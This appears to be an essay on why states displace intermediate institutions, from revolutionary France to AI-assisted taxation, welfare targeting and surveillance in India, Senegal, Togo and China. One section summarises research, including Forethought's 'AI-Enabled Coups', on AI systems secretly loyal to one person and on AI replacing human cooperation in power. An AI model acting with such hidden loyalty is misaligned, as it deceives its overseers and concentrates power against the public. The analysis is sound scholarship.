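France removed most of its intermediate institutions before it had railways or the telegraph. In 1748 the philosopher Montesquieu had defended these institutions as limits on royal power. Levy (2015) explains in *Corps Intermédiaires, Civil Society, and the Art of Association* that Montesquieu meant the self-government of cities, provinces, guilds and the Church. He gave special importance to the parlements, aristocratic courts that guarded the law, and thought they did much good even in their weakened state.

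Alexis de Tocqueville, in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), argued that the monarchy had taken power away from most of these bodies long before the revolutionaries abolished them. He used administrative files to describe a royal council that governed the provinces through about thirty intendants, whom the king appointed and could recall. Nobles kept their tax exemptions and many of their feudal dues, but most no longer governed anyone. In 1692 Louis XIV ended most town elections and put the offices up for sale. Towns could buy back the right to hold elections, but the Crown then cancelled it and sold it again. A parish that wanted to mend its church roof needed the council's permission, which often took more than a year.

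The king had displaced the nobles and largely taken control of the towns, using letters, horses and a small staff. Better roads may have helped, but money was a more obvious motive in 1692, when Louis was fighting an expensive war.

Tocqueville probably overstated how empty these bodies had become. Many later historians have stressed that intendants had few staff and relied on cooperation from local notables. Some provinces, such as Languedoc and Brittany, still had assemblies that negotiated over taxes. The parlements also kept enough power to obstruct the king. In 1787 the Parlement of Paris refused to register new taxes, which helped force him to call the Estates General, the national assembly whose meeting in 1789 began the Revolution.

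The revolutionaries went much further. In August 1789 the new National Assembly ended the special privileges of provinces and towns, and in November it took control of the Church's property. During 1790 it replaced the provinces with 83 departments, abolished monastic vows, put the clergy on the state payroll and closed the parlements. It abolished the guilds in March 1791. That June, the Le Chapelier law banned people in the same trade from organising to defend their common interests. Isaac Le Chapelier, the deputy who proposed it, said that nobody should encourage citizens to have "an intermediary interest" that separated them from the public interest. French workers could not legally form trade unions until 1884.

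None of this depended on direct rule becoming cheaper. France's first long-distance telegraph, a chain of semaphore towers, opened in 1794, and its railways came decades later. The state was close to bankruptcy, with interest on its debts taking about half of its revenue, which largely explains why the Assembly seized the Church's land. It doesn't explain the Le Chapelier law, because banning workers' associations raised no money. The main reason for that law seems to have been the belief that no organised group should stand between the citizen and the nation.

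Abolition did not immediately produce direct rule either. The Assembly at first let voters in each department choose its officials, and Napoleon did not put a prefect appointed from Paris in charge of every department until 1800. A country can lose its intermediaries before the central government is ready to replace them. It can also extend direct rule while they survive, as the United States did with its states and cities.

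Rulers can also remove an intermediary they still need. In 1767 the Spanish Crown expelled the Jesuits, a Catholic religious order, from its Mexican territories. The order had helped extend and stabilise colonial rule, but officials had come to fear its wealth and its ability to resist them. Garfias and Sellars find in *The Political Consequences of the Jesuit Expulsion from New Spain* (2024) that seizing the order's assets helped the state in the short term, but the longer-term effects on its power and resources were mostly unfavourable.

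### War, wealth and ideology

Many scholars attribute the growth of central government mainly to war, which forces rulers to raise more money. War did matter in the United States, where the number of federal staff in Washington rose sharply during the Civil War, and it could explain much of the government's overall growth. But Mastrorocco and Teso compared counties in the same years and accounted for where the fighting took place, so war is a poor explanation for why officials reached some counties sooner than others.

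Economic growth gives a government more to tax and can lead citizens to demand more public services. In the American data, a one standard deviation improvement in a county's access to markets raised the chance of a federal presence by 14%, while an equivalent cut in travel time to Washington raised it by 31%. Railways contributed to both changes, so it is hard to learn much from national totals. The French central government, for example, roughly doubled its staff between 1846 and 1886, but France was building railways, getting richer and fighting wars in the same period.

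Ideology is harder to measure, and it matters most in the French case. An ideological cause is compatible with the premise that cheaper direct rule displaces intermediaries, since displacement can have other causes too. But a government hostile to churches or unions may suppress them even when doing so doesn't make ruling cheaper, so the decline of intermediaries is weak evidence that direct rule has become cheaper.

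The best support for the premise comes from the Mexican silver districts, where information improved first and the displacement of encomenderos then sped up. But the Crown was already replacing encomenderos across the colony, and mercury only sped this up. The Crown also had especially strong reasons to displace them, because they held revenue it wanted and had once used force against it. American states and cities mostly did work that the federal government was not trying to take over, and the Congolese chiefs kept the head tax even as they lost their courts.

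The premise is therefore too strong. When direct rule becomes cheaper, a ruler is more likely to displace an intermediary that is too weak to resist much and holds money or power the ruler wants. Otherwise, the central government may add its own officials and leave the intermediary in place.

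## How AI lowers the cost of governing each person directly

Railways and mercury sales helped governments learn what was going on in distant places, but clerks still had to read the reports and officials still had to act on them. The third premise is that AI makes direct rule much cheaper. Whether it does depends on how much of that work software can take over.

### One tax rule from start to finish

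Rozenshtein describes AI in government as a three-stage pipeline of collecting data, analysing it and acting on the result. Value-added tax is a useful example because several governments have automated parts of its enforcement. A business charges the tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it has paid to its suppliers, so it can cut its bill by inventing purchases. Some firms exist only to supply the fake invoices. Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2018) cite media reports that put the loss from such firms at about $300 million in Delhi alone.

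Tax collection used to require clerks to type in paper returns and inspectors to visit any business whose invoices the tax office wanted to see. Electronic filing removes most of that work without AI. AI helps when the records do not quite agree. India's goods and services tax system now uses it to pair buyers' invoices with sellers' when the entries differ, according to Chartered Secretary (2026), an Indian professional journal.

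Analysis means deciding which returns deserve a closer look. *A network and machine learning approach to detect Value Added Tax fraud* (2021) describes how Bulgaria's revenue agency did this. Each month, risk rules marked 15,000 returns as suspicious. Staff applied further criteria to cut these to 500, and audits then identified about 100 taxpayers who had taken part in fraud. The paper's model replaced the staff's step by estimating each taxpayer's probability of fraud. It produced a list of 200 taxpayers that auditors would still have to check. Half of those listed had only just entered the risky group.

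Acting on the result takes more people. Officials visit the address of a suspected sham firm to see whether a business exists there. Officials also cancel registrations, pursue missing tax and hear objections. Software can already send a notice or hold back a refund, but a person has to make the visit, although it matters less if other records show that the firm has no staff, stock or electricity bill.

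So far, automation has gone furthest in collection and analysis. That may be enough to make a ruler choose direct rule. In the earlier worked example, direct rule cost 45 and the intermediary kept 30. If the 45 consists of 10 for collection, 15 for analysis and 20 for action, and software cuts the first two by nine tenths, direct rule costs 22.5, and a ruler who faces no resistance will prefer it. But better detection also produces more cases to pursue. If that raises the cost of action from 20 to 27, direct rule costs 29.5, only 0.5 less than the intermediary keeps.

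### When leniency becomes a choice

Rozenshtein imagines a president who orders a single system to identify every visitor who has overstayed a visa and to start proceedings against each of them. The immigration agency would no longer set priorities, and its officers would carry out whatever the system ordered.

Rozenshtein thinks this would also unsettle the law on enforcement discretion. The US Supreme Court presumes that judges cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule, because agencies have to ration scarce resources. That reason weakens if finding a violation and preparing the case take almost no resources. A president could argue that the constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed allows or even requires total enforcement. Total enforcement would also be harsher than Congress intended because, as Rozenshtein points out, lawmakers set severe penalties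 expecting prosecutors to save them for serious cases.

His scenario still includes officers, however, and a government with a complete list of offenders but a limited number of officers, cells and judges must choose whom to pursue. When only the local police knew who was breaking a rule, they decided whom to leave alone. Once the central government has the list, it can make that choice itself and see which local forces ignore the names it sends. Discretion may therefore move to the central government long before it disappears.

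### A stand-in for the leader

Even a leader with complete information cannot make every decision. Rozenshtein estimates that the most diligent presidents could attend to only 20 or 30 major issues and left the rest to officials. He recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened.

Rozenshtein thinks AI could act as the president's "cognitive proxy". Developers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and public statements. Every agency would then submit its memos and draft rules to the model, which would supply a presidential opinion even on matters the president had never heard of, such as a wetlands permit. Staff would occasionally show the president a sample of these opinions to check that the model was still accurate.

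He offers a modest precedent from early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, used a model from Meta to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. The team later used AI to judge whether the work employees described was essential. Sorting emails is much easier than predicting a president's view of a wetlands permit, and campaign speeches cover little of what a government does. On many questions the model's answer would be made up, and officials who followed it would be obeying the model's developers, or chance, more than the president.

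A leader who governed through AI would still face the agency problem. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, warns that someone could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to another person. The leader would have fewer human agents to worry about, but would depend heavily on the few people who trained and ran the AI.

The proxy could also extend beyond the central government. A ministry that has gained control of counties by requiring them to use its software could add the same model to that software.

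### From helping officials to replacing them

Earlier tools mostly made officials faster or easier to supervise. A telegraph could carry an order to a distant garrison in minutes, but the soldiers still had to obey it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI is different because it could replace people throughout the state. It holds that governments serve human interests partly because they need human labour and cooperation, and would have less reason to serve those interests if that need ended.

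They apply this to taxes, security forces and law. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them educated and productive. If AI did most of the work, more of the revenue would come from AI profits, and the government might come to resemble those oil states that give citizens little attention because they do not need their taxes. Soldiers and police can refuse an order, and a government risks losing their support if it badly mistreats the people they come from. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply a rule. If AI drafted and interpreted the rules, fewer people would be able to do so, and citizens might need their own AI to understand what the law required.

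Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about personal power. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and this dependence spreads power through a society. A leader with a personally loyal AI workforce would not need their support. Strikes would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

If this is right, AI would affect the earlier formula differently from railways and mercury records. Those tools mainly lowered *c*, the cost of seeing and administering a province. An AI workforce could also lower *r*, the cost of overcoming resistance, because many intermediaries resist by withholding work. For example, a walkout by county clerks causes a crisis only if nobody else can process the county's payments.

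No state has yet done without human cooperation on this scale, so these are arguments about incentives, not findings. Oil states are the closest comparison, and even they need soldiers and clerks. Forethought's scenario requires robots that can replace troops and AI that surpasses the best human experts, far more than Rozenshtein's argument requires. The argument about taxes also implies that if companies owned the AI, a state that stopped depending on workers' taxes would depend on those companies instead.

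A government can weaken its officials' independence without replacing any of them. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power by slowing down, leaking or refusing orders, because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. States now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records that used to sit in separate systems, so an illiberal leader can find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers.

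Civil servants are not an intermediate institution, but Nagawa's reasoning applies equally to a county clerk or a bank's legal department. A ministry that waits three months for an answer may not know whether the clerk is obstructing it or has too much work, just as a king could not tell a bad harvest from a dishonest governor. If the ministry can see the clerk's caseload and messages, the clerk can no longer blame a deliberate delay on overwork.

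### Welfare payments in India

The best early evidence on reaching people directly comes from technology simpler than AI. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) tested biometric payment cards (Smartcards) in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The cards covered pensions and a programme that guaranteed rural households up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Local officials recorded who had worked, and some claimed wages in the names of people who had received neither work nor money. With the cards, recipients proved their identity biometrically when they collected their pay.

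The state government let the researchers randomise the order in which 157 subdistricts, with about 19 million people, adopted the system. After two years, only about half of the payments in the first group of subdistricts used Smartcards. Even so, households there earned 24% more from the work programme, while the government spent no more on it. The researchers estimate that leakage, the share of the money that never reached its intended recipients, fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%. Leakage from pensions fell by 2.8 points, or 47%. People did not lose access, and the share of households that reported doing work under the programme rose by 7.1 points, apparently because officials found it harder to report work that never happened and had to provide some.

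Besides introducing biometric identification, the reform changed which organisations handled the money, and locally hired bank employees made the payments in the villages. Workers got their wages sooner wherever this new arrangement operated, whether or not they had a card, but leakage fell only among cardholders. This breakdown is not experimental, but it suggests that biometrics reduced theft while the change of organisation reduced delay. The state could now pay workers without going through some of its own officials, though it relied on banks to do so.

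A later reform in the state of Jharkhand, which imposed stricter biometric requirements on subsidised food using Aadhaar, India's national identity system, went less well. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) found that corruption fell but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point. Jharkhand had also cancelled ration cards that it attributed to "ghost" beneficiaries. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, the same economists found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households.

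Even the favorable findings from Jharkhand are disputed. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors objected that public summaries of the study wrongly implied there was experimental evidence that leakage fell after the biometric checks began. *Aadhaar's success story deserves a closer look*, in Tech Policy Press, adds that the Smartcards ran on a separate state database, so their success is weak evidence for Aadhaar.

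The two states probably differed because they handled failed identification differently. In Andhra Pradesh, about half of the payments still went out without a Smartcard, so people without a card could still be paid. A government that requires a match before it pays saves more money, but partly by withholding payments from people who were entitled to them.

### Cash aid in Togo

Togo's government wanted to send money to poor people during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it had no register of who was poor and no time to build one. In April 2020 it launched Novissi, a programme that paid about $10 every two weeks through mobile phones. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped extend the programme to rural areas.

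Researchers first used estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units. Then they surveyed a sample of phone subscribers about their living standards and trained a model to recognise patterns of phone use that went with poverty. The model could estimate how poor every subscriber in those cantons was, including people no official had met.

The programme had enough money for the poorest 29% of people in the eligible areas. The phone model would have missed 53% of them, while the other methods available to the government would have missed 59% to 78%. A good register would have done better. In a simulated national programme, the phone model missed 50% of the poorest people, while a well-calibrated score built from household survey data missed 37%. Machine learning was most useful here as a substitute for an administration that Togo lacked.

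The method also had problems that a better model would not have fixed. People without access to a phone could not receive the money. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of payments that went to the right people fell by 10% to 14%, which erased most of the method's advantage over targeting by geography. Someone would have to keep surveying households to keep the system accurate. The government also depended on Togo's two mobile operators for the phone records it used in place of village officials' lists of the poor.

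### Property tax in Dakar

A more recent experiment compared software with officials doing the same job. In Senegal, property tax depends on what a home would earn in rent, but few rents appear in any public record, so officials walked the streets and estimated them. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods of the capital, Dakar, with more than 41,600 properties. In half of the neighbourhoods, officials used their judgement. In the other half, an algorithm combined satellite data with building features recorded by officials. The researchers then tested a version that used only remotely collected data, and compared every method with professional valuations of 2,289 properties.

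The algorithm with officials' input came 45% closer to the professional values than the officials did. The version without their input came 56% closer, because officials had entered some building features wrongly. This matters for the third premise because taking people out of the process worked better than giving them a tool. Assessed tax rose by 68%, and the amount owners paid per unit of assessment cost rose from 8.5 to 35.

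The results also complicate Rozenshtein's defence of discretion as room for mercy. Dakar's officials did show some mercy, valuing the same home in photographs 31% lower when told that its owner was retired. But they undervalued expensive homes more than others, so the most expensive fifth of properties faced an effective tax rate of 1.7% and the least expensive fifth 3.8%. Using the algorithm without officials' input raised the rate on the most expensive fifth to 6.6%. The officials mostly did not know what expensive homes were worth. The researchers found little sign of bribery, since officials made the same mistakes with photographs, where they had nothing to gain.

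Officials did better than the algorithm on the cheapest properties. They were less likely to overvalue them and seemed to make good use of what they learned on the spot. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving the cheapest fifth of properties to officials if the government wants to avoid overtaxing poor owners. This fits the earlier point that some local knowledge is never recorded.

In a survey that used hypothetical tax bills, owners were about as willing to pay when an algorithm had set the value as when an official had. As in Congo, legitimacy seems to matter less in taxation than in settling disputes, although the survey compared software with a government official, not a respected local chief. Trained assessors also made the 4,916 valuations used to build the algorithm, and the national treasury still had to deliver the bills and collect the money.

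### Findings that nobody acts on

Tax agencies have adopted AI quickly. Half of the respondents in a survey of 25 Commonwealth tax administrations use it to detect fraud, according to *How can AI help detect non-compliance and improve tax enforcement?*, a post from the IGC, an economic research centre. The post also reports that using a model to flag the clients of sham firms in Ecuador led to an 81% increase in additional taxes collected, and that similar tools in India raised auditors' hit rate by 15 percentage points.

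Identifying offenders more accurately does not guarantee more enforcement. Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, trained a model on several years of tax returns from an Indian state to find sham firms, and inspectors visited some of the firms it flagged. The model was accurate on past data and in the field. But the researchers found no significant increase in cancelled registrations or recovered tax among the inspected firms, compared with flagged firms randomly chosen to be left uninspected.

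They give two reasons. One is selection bias, which occurs when the cases a model learns from or is tested on are not typical of the cases that matter. The other is friction between the model and the department's existing procedures. The department obtained better information but did not become much better at using it.

Tax inspectors in Senegal responded similarly to software. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues had inspectors choose half of the country's annual audits and a risk-scoring algorithm choose the other half. The inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than their own, and the algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion. These inspectors may have been right to be wary. Knebelmann and colleagues note that nobody could train the algorithm on known cases of evasion, so it worked more like a standard checklist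 of risks. The inspectors were also highly skilled, whereas Dakar's property officials knew little about the values they were estimating.

More capable AI would probably improve the choices. It could also reduce inaction by cancelling a sham firm's registration and sending a demand to each of its clients without waiting for a busy inspector to open the file. Someone would still have to give the software legal authority to act, and the department that ignored its advice might well oppose that.

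### Errors, force and the courts

Better AI would only partly overcome the limits of bad data. Software can reconcile two spellings of a name or estimate a rent from a satellite image, but it can't recover a cash payment that nobody recorded. People who want to avoid the state can also learn which records to stay out of.

Wrongful matches should become rarer as models improve, but a government that checks everyone will still make many mistakes. Rozenshtein cites accuracy of over 99.9% for the best facial recognition. Suppose a system with 99.9% accuracy checks 50 million visitors, of whom 1% have overstayed. It will correctly flag 499,500 people and wrongly flag 49,500, so about one flagged person in eleven will be innocent. Human officials may make more errors per case, but they never examined 50 million cases. AI could also review complaints quickly. The Jharkhand evidence suggests that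 this would matter a great deal if people who lost their rations could reach the system and the system could consider evidence outside the faulty record.

Automating physical enforcement takes robots as well as software. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might eventually cost less than $1 an hour, but adds that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task. Many penalties don't require force, since officials in the capital can stop a benefit or withhold a refund from their office. To freeze wages or savings, the government usually has to order an employer or a bank to do it.

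The courts are a different kind of limit, because a right to a hearing does not depend on how well the software works. Chartered Secretary describes tension between India's automated tax enforcement and taxpayers' right to due process. One provision can deny even an honest buyer credit for tax that its supplier failed to pay, and another lets officials block credit they suspect is fraudulent. Judges could slow such systems by requiring a hearing first. But Rozenshtein thinks US courts might accept automated enforcement if it proved more accurate and consistent than human officials, in which case better AI would weaken this limit too.

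AI therefore lowers the cost of direct rule, but unevenly. The savings are largest for taxes and payments that already leave a digital trail, and smallest where someone has to use force or settle a dispute that depends on unrecorded facts. Intermediaries that mainly keep records or check claims for the state are the easiest to replace. Those that own the records or the payment network, as the phone companies did in Togo, may become more useful to the state for a time.

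## China: digital surveillance and human go-betweens

If easier direct rule displaces intermediaries anywhere today, it should do so in China. The central government has been building digital surveillance since around 2000, the courts seldom restrain it, and the Communist Party has little tolerance for organisations it does not supervise.

China is an imperfect test, because many of its local bodies had little independence to begin with. The Party decides who leads each city and county, but these governments control a lot of money. A county, which has about 500,000 residents on average, keeps a share of the taxes it collects and has considerable freedom in spending it. Neighbourhood committees are legally self-governing, but in practice they mostly do what the local government tells them. Temple associations, lineages (groups of families with a common ancestor) and unregistered churches are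 more independent.

### Databases, cameras and county police

A dictator often cannot tell committed opponents from people who are merely unhappy. He can spend on welfare for everyone, which discourages the unhappy from joining a protest, or he can try to find the committed opponents and arrest them. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, argues that digital surveillance makes arrests the better option, so a government that has it will repress more and spend less on welfare.

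Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a national police project. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a police blacklist books a train to Beijing to petition the central government, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

By 2005 about 40 prefectures, the level of government between province and county, had finished this phase, and about 280 had not. Xu compared how county budgets changed in the two groups. Counties with a finished system went on to spend 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. A second method, which allows for differences in earlier spending, gives 3.6%, which Xu treats as the lower bound. Welfare spending grew more slowly in the same counties. The shortfall in welfare and other public spending was about 60% larger than the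 increase in security spending, so that increase does not explain the whole shortfall.

The second phase put street cameras in 660 pilot counties and urban districts. Local governments in these places each detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than those elsewhere. The average was only 0.13 a year, so detentions nearly doubled. By 2017 the gap had closed, possibly because local governments had already detained most dissidents or because people had learned to hide.

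These results are weaker evidence on spending than on detentions, because security budgets also cover ordinary crime. Xu also identified the 40 early prefectures from awards for excellent work, so their police may already have been more capable. Even if the results are accurate, they do not show the central government displacing counties. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, but county police used its alerts and county security budgets grew. Counties partly replaced welfare with surveillance as a way to prevent protest, and they remained in charge of both.

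In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) come closer to showing machines replacing people. They matched 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with local security agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.2 standard deviations.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because places with more unrest buy more of the technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which makes protests more or less likely. In prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more AI, weather that favors protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where police had built up cameras as well as AI, the effect was reduced by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools. The estimate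 of a quarter is imprecise, and although the weather is random, the police's AI purchases were not. Still, the comparison with hospitals and schools makes it less likely that the result only reflects better-run local governments.

A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Software had apparently taken over some of patrol officers' work. But patrol officers are government employees, and the main analysis covers only purchases by prefectures, not those by the central and provincial governments. That analysis shows local governments getting better at a job the central government expects them to do. Beraja and colleagues also caution against concluding that China's stability already rests mainly on AI.

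### Pollution monitors and the cities they watched

The central government has also used technology to watch local governments. Since 2005 it has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets, which gave them a reason to under-report pollution. They could do this while their own staff controlled the readings, but automatic monitors made it harder.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 comparisons of pollution readings from just before and just after monitoring became automatic. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of particles in the air, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Real pollution does not jump on the day a new machine starts working, so the sudden rise is a sign of earlier misreporting. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that residents had believed the old figures.

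This is the clearest Chinese example of technology solving the agency problem described earlier. The cities could no longer misreport, but they still regulated their own factories and traffic, and they soon adapted. A study in the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) found 121 documents in which 72 cities set out special measures near the monitors, such as limits on coal and traffic. Satellites were 10.1% less likely to detect industrial activity within three kilometres of a monitor than in unmonitored areas. The air near the monitors did get cleaner, but their readings no longer represented air quality across the city.

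Some officials used cruder methods. They sprayed water near the sensors, and in the city of Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the equipment. In 2016 the central government responded by taking nearly 1,500 stations from the cities. It paid six private firms to run them because it lacked enough trained staff to do so itself. To prevent collusion, it gave each firm cities scattered across several provinces and paid the running costs directly.

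*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities got around this by giving the firms other work. The chance that a city had awarded a contract to its assigned firm was 12.5% before the reform and rose by 16.6 percentage points afterwards. The rise came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion, so career incentives are a likely explanation. After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite measurements did not change. Officials also took action against fewer polluting firms near the stations.

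Fisman and colleagues estimate that, in the cities that did this, collusion undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in air quality. The range is wide because the calculation is rough, but even at the lower figure most of the gain disappeared. The central government had replaced one unreliable agent with another. It might do better by using software to compare every station with satellite data, much as the researchers did, though satellite readings are less precise. With more capable AI, it might also need fewer technicians, and so might not have to hire the firms at all.

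### Informants and neighbourhood staff

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* that China's surveillance depends more on people than on advanced technology. He puts the number of citizen informants at 16 million (WBUR, 2024). Domestic security spending grew twenty-fourfold between 1991 and 2020, so the state kept this network while also buying a great deal of equipment.

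Pei calls the arrangement "distributed surveillance". In an interview with The Diplomat about his book *The Sentinel State* (2024), he explains that the Party divides the work among security agencies, state-owned companies, universities and neighbourhood committees, with a Party committee coordinating them. This lets China manage with a small secret police. In China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, Pei calculates that China would need about 8.5 million secret police officers to match East Germany's ratio of secret police to population. It has about 2 million uniformed police of all kinds. A review of the book in Pacific Affairs gives his estimate that about 1% of the population, roughly 14 million people, is under routine surveillance.

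These numbers are rough because the system is secret. They show that the state uses informants, but not that it needs them. Most informants are unpaid, so replacing them with software would save little money. Informants can also report things that cameras cannot record. A camera can record ten workers entering a restaurant, but one of the workers can report that they discussed a strike. AI that reads private messages may narrow this advantage, at least when workers plan strikes on their phones.

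The arrangement may also have a political reason. A secret police force of 8.5 million would endanger the leaders it served, whereas informants scattered among workplaces and housing blocks cannot easily act together. Xu similarly argues that digital surveillance reduces a dictator's dependence on human agents who might turn on him. If so, AI threatens the jobs of professional secret police sooner than those of part-time informants.

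Technology has also changed the work of neighbourhood staff. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe the government merging digital tools with grassroots organisations. Under "grid management", a city divides its neighbourhoods into small cells and assigns each to a worker, who visits residents, deals with minor problems and reports through a phone app. The worker's superiors can see a record of visits and unresolved complaints, so a worker who ignores an awkward household now has to leave a gap in the record or make up an entry.

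Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and learn what they can get away with. People may find it harder to get used to repeated visits from a neighbour than to a camera.

### Brokers, lineages and temples

Chinese local governments have raised much of their revenue from land, and to sell it they must first persuade or force residents to leave. Lynette Ong, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, did fieldwork on land seizures and housing demolition every year from 2011 to 2019. In *Outsourcing Repression*, a Made in China Journal interview about her book of the same name, she distinguishes hired thugs, who add to the state's capacity for violence, from political, social and economic brokers, who win compliance through their relationships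 with residents. A broker might be a retired neighbour who calls every evening until all the families have signed an agreement to leave.

Ong saw the same method during the COVID-19 pandemic. Volunteers and neighbourhood committees took temperatures and enforced the rules, and for more than two years few people resisted. She told Macdonald (2023) that anyone who refuses to comply is "ostracized", which is a powerful threat where so much depends on relationships. People did resist during the Shanghai lockdown of 2022, so there was a limit to what neighbours could persuade them to accept.

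China had excellent digital tools for this task. A health code on people's phones could keep them out of a building or off a train, but it didn't help persuade a frightened family to accept quarantine.

In *The Art of Political Control in China* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Mattingly studied lineages and temple associations, whose leaders villagers trust because of family ties, shared rituals and past favours. He found that when local officials brought these leaders into village government, the leaders helped them take land and enforce unpopular policies such as birth quotas. Leaders who stayed outside were better placed to organise resistance, though their lineages might otherwise be no different.

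This is capture, and it depends on the group having a real following, because officials have no use for a lineage leader whom nobody respects. Loyal followers usually protect an intermediary, but a captured leader can use the same loyalty to lower resistance to the state's other demands. Surveillance can make capture easier by showing officials which leaders people listen to and whether those leaders keep their side of the bargain, but it does not create the loyalty.

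### Local governments and companies as builders of AI

Local governments also decide much of how China uses AI. In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu calls much of the country's centralisation in this field "aspirational and rhetorical". The central government sets targets and judges local officials on whether they meet them, without much regard to how. Officials can therefore experiment, and the central government may later adopt what works. China's national law on personal data followed local trials of this kind.

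The courts show the limits of this freedom. Local governments pay judges and influence their appointment, and they often intervene to protect local firms. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told lower courts to use AI widely, including to check whether judges follow its ethics codes and guiding cases. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen launched a system that analyzes past cases and recommends orders to the judge. The judge still signs the order, but a departure from the recommendation is now easy to spot. How much this reduces local influence depends on who sets up the software and who reads its alerts.

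Wu thinks private companies have gained the most, because courts rely on them to build, secure and update these systems. They have probably gained influence, but that doesn't make them independent. More than 92% of large Chinese companies had a Party cell by 2023, and Wu accepts that the state keeps overall control. Lynette Ong's newer *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* supports a less hopeful reading. It describes private companies that detect sensitive words, flood platforms with propaganda and suppress posts more precisely than the state could alone. Ong expects them to cooperate for as long as it is profitable. The state needs these companies, but so far it has mostly used them against people with less power than either.

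The health codes, which Alibaba and Tencent designed with local governments, showed that local officials can also use digital tools for their own purposes. In June 2022 people who had lost access to their savings in rural banks planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. Officials there turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red, which barred them from travelling although they posed no health risk. A few officials were thus able to stop a protest in an afternoon. Their superiors punished five officials, but only after depositors had complained online and there had been a public outcry.

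Newer AI has followed a similar pattern. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "digital employees" based on a model from the company DeepSeek. They check documents and pass residents' requests to the right office, and each has a human "guardian" who is responsible for its work. In October 2025 the central government issued guidelines that describe such models as aids to officials. Under the guidelines, counties should in principle use models and computing power from higher levels of government instead of building their own. Futian's experiment shows that districts can still take the initiative, but the guidelines matter more for the counties' future, because a county that uses a model chosen by the province has less room to interpret a rule in its own way.

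### Registering and watching religious bodies

China recognises five religions and requires their congregations to register with the government and work under official associations. Registered churches, mosques and temples had therefore lost much of their independence before digital surveillance arrived. Technology has given the government more information about individual believers and clergy.

In 2023 ChinaAid, a Christian campaign group based in the United States, reported that worshippers in Henan had to enter their personal details in an app called Smart Religion and reserve a place before attending a service. It is unclear how strictly officials enforced this. Where they enforced it, congregations kept their buildings and pastors but could no longer let people attend anonymously.

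Surveillance has gone much further in Xinjiang, a region with a large Muslim population. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) analysed a police app that flagged people for investigation, including those who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Officials then visited the people it flagged, questioned them and entered their answers in the app. Even here, the software depended on a very large number of officials going door to door.

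The state has suppressed unregistered churches more than it has supervised them. In 2018 officials told Zion Church, a large Protestant congregation in Beijing, to install security cameras. The church refused, and officials closed its premises. Its pastors moved services online and started groups in dozens of other cities, so for several years technology helped the church as well as the state. In September 2025 the government banned clergy from preaching through livestreams or chat groups outside approved religious platforms. The next month, police detained nearly 30 of Zion's pastors and staff, including its founder, Jin Mingri.

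Zion had followers and money and refused to be watched, which gave the state reasons to suppress it. A simple theory about costs does not fit this history, because the church did no administrative work that the state could take over more cheaply.

### Capture without displacement

None of this evidence shows the Chinese state using technology to replace its intermediaries on a large scale. Counties still make arrests, cities still regulate factories, and neighbourhood staff still knock on doors. Some police patrols have ended, but the police were already part of the state. The second premise, that rulers displace intermediaries when direct rule takes fewer resources, is therefore poorly supported in China, where the evidence for it should be strongest.

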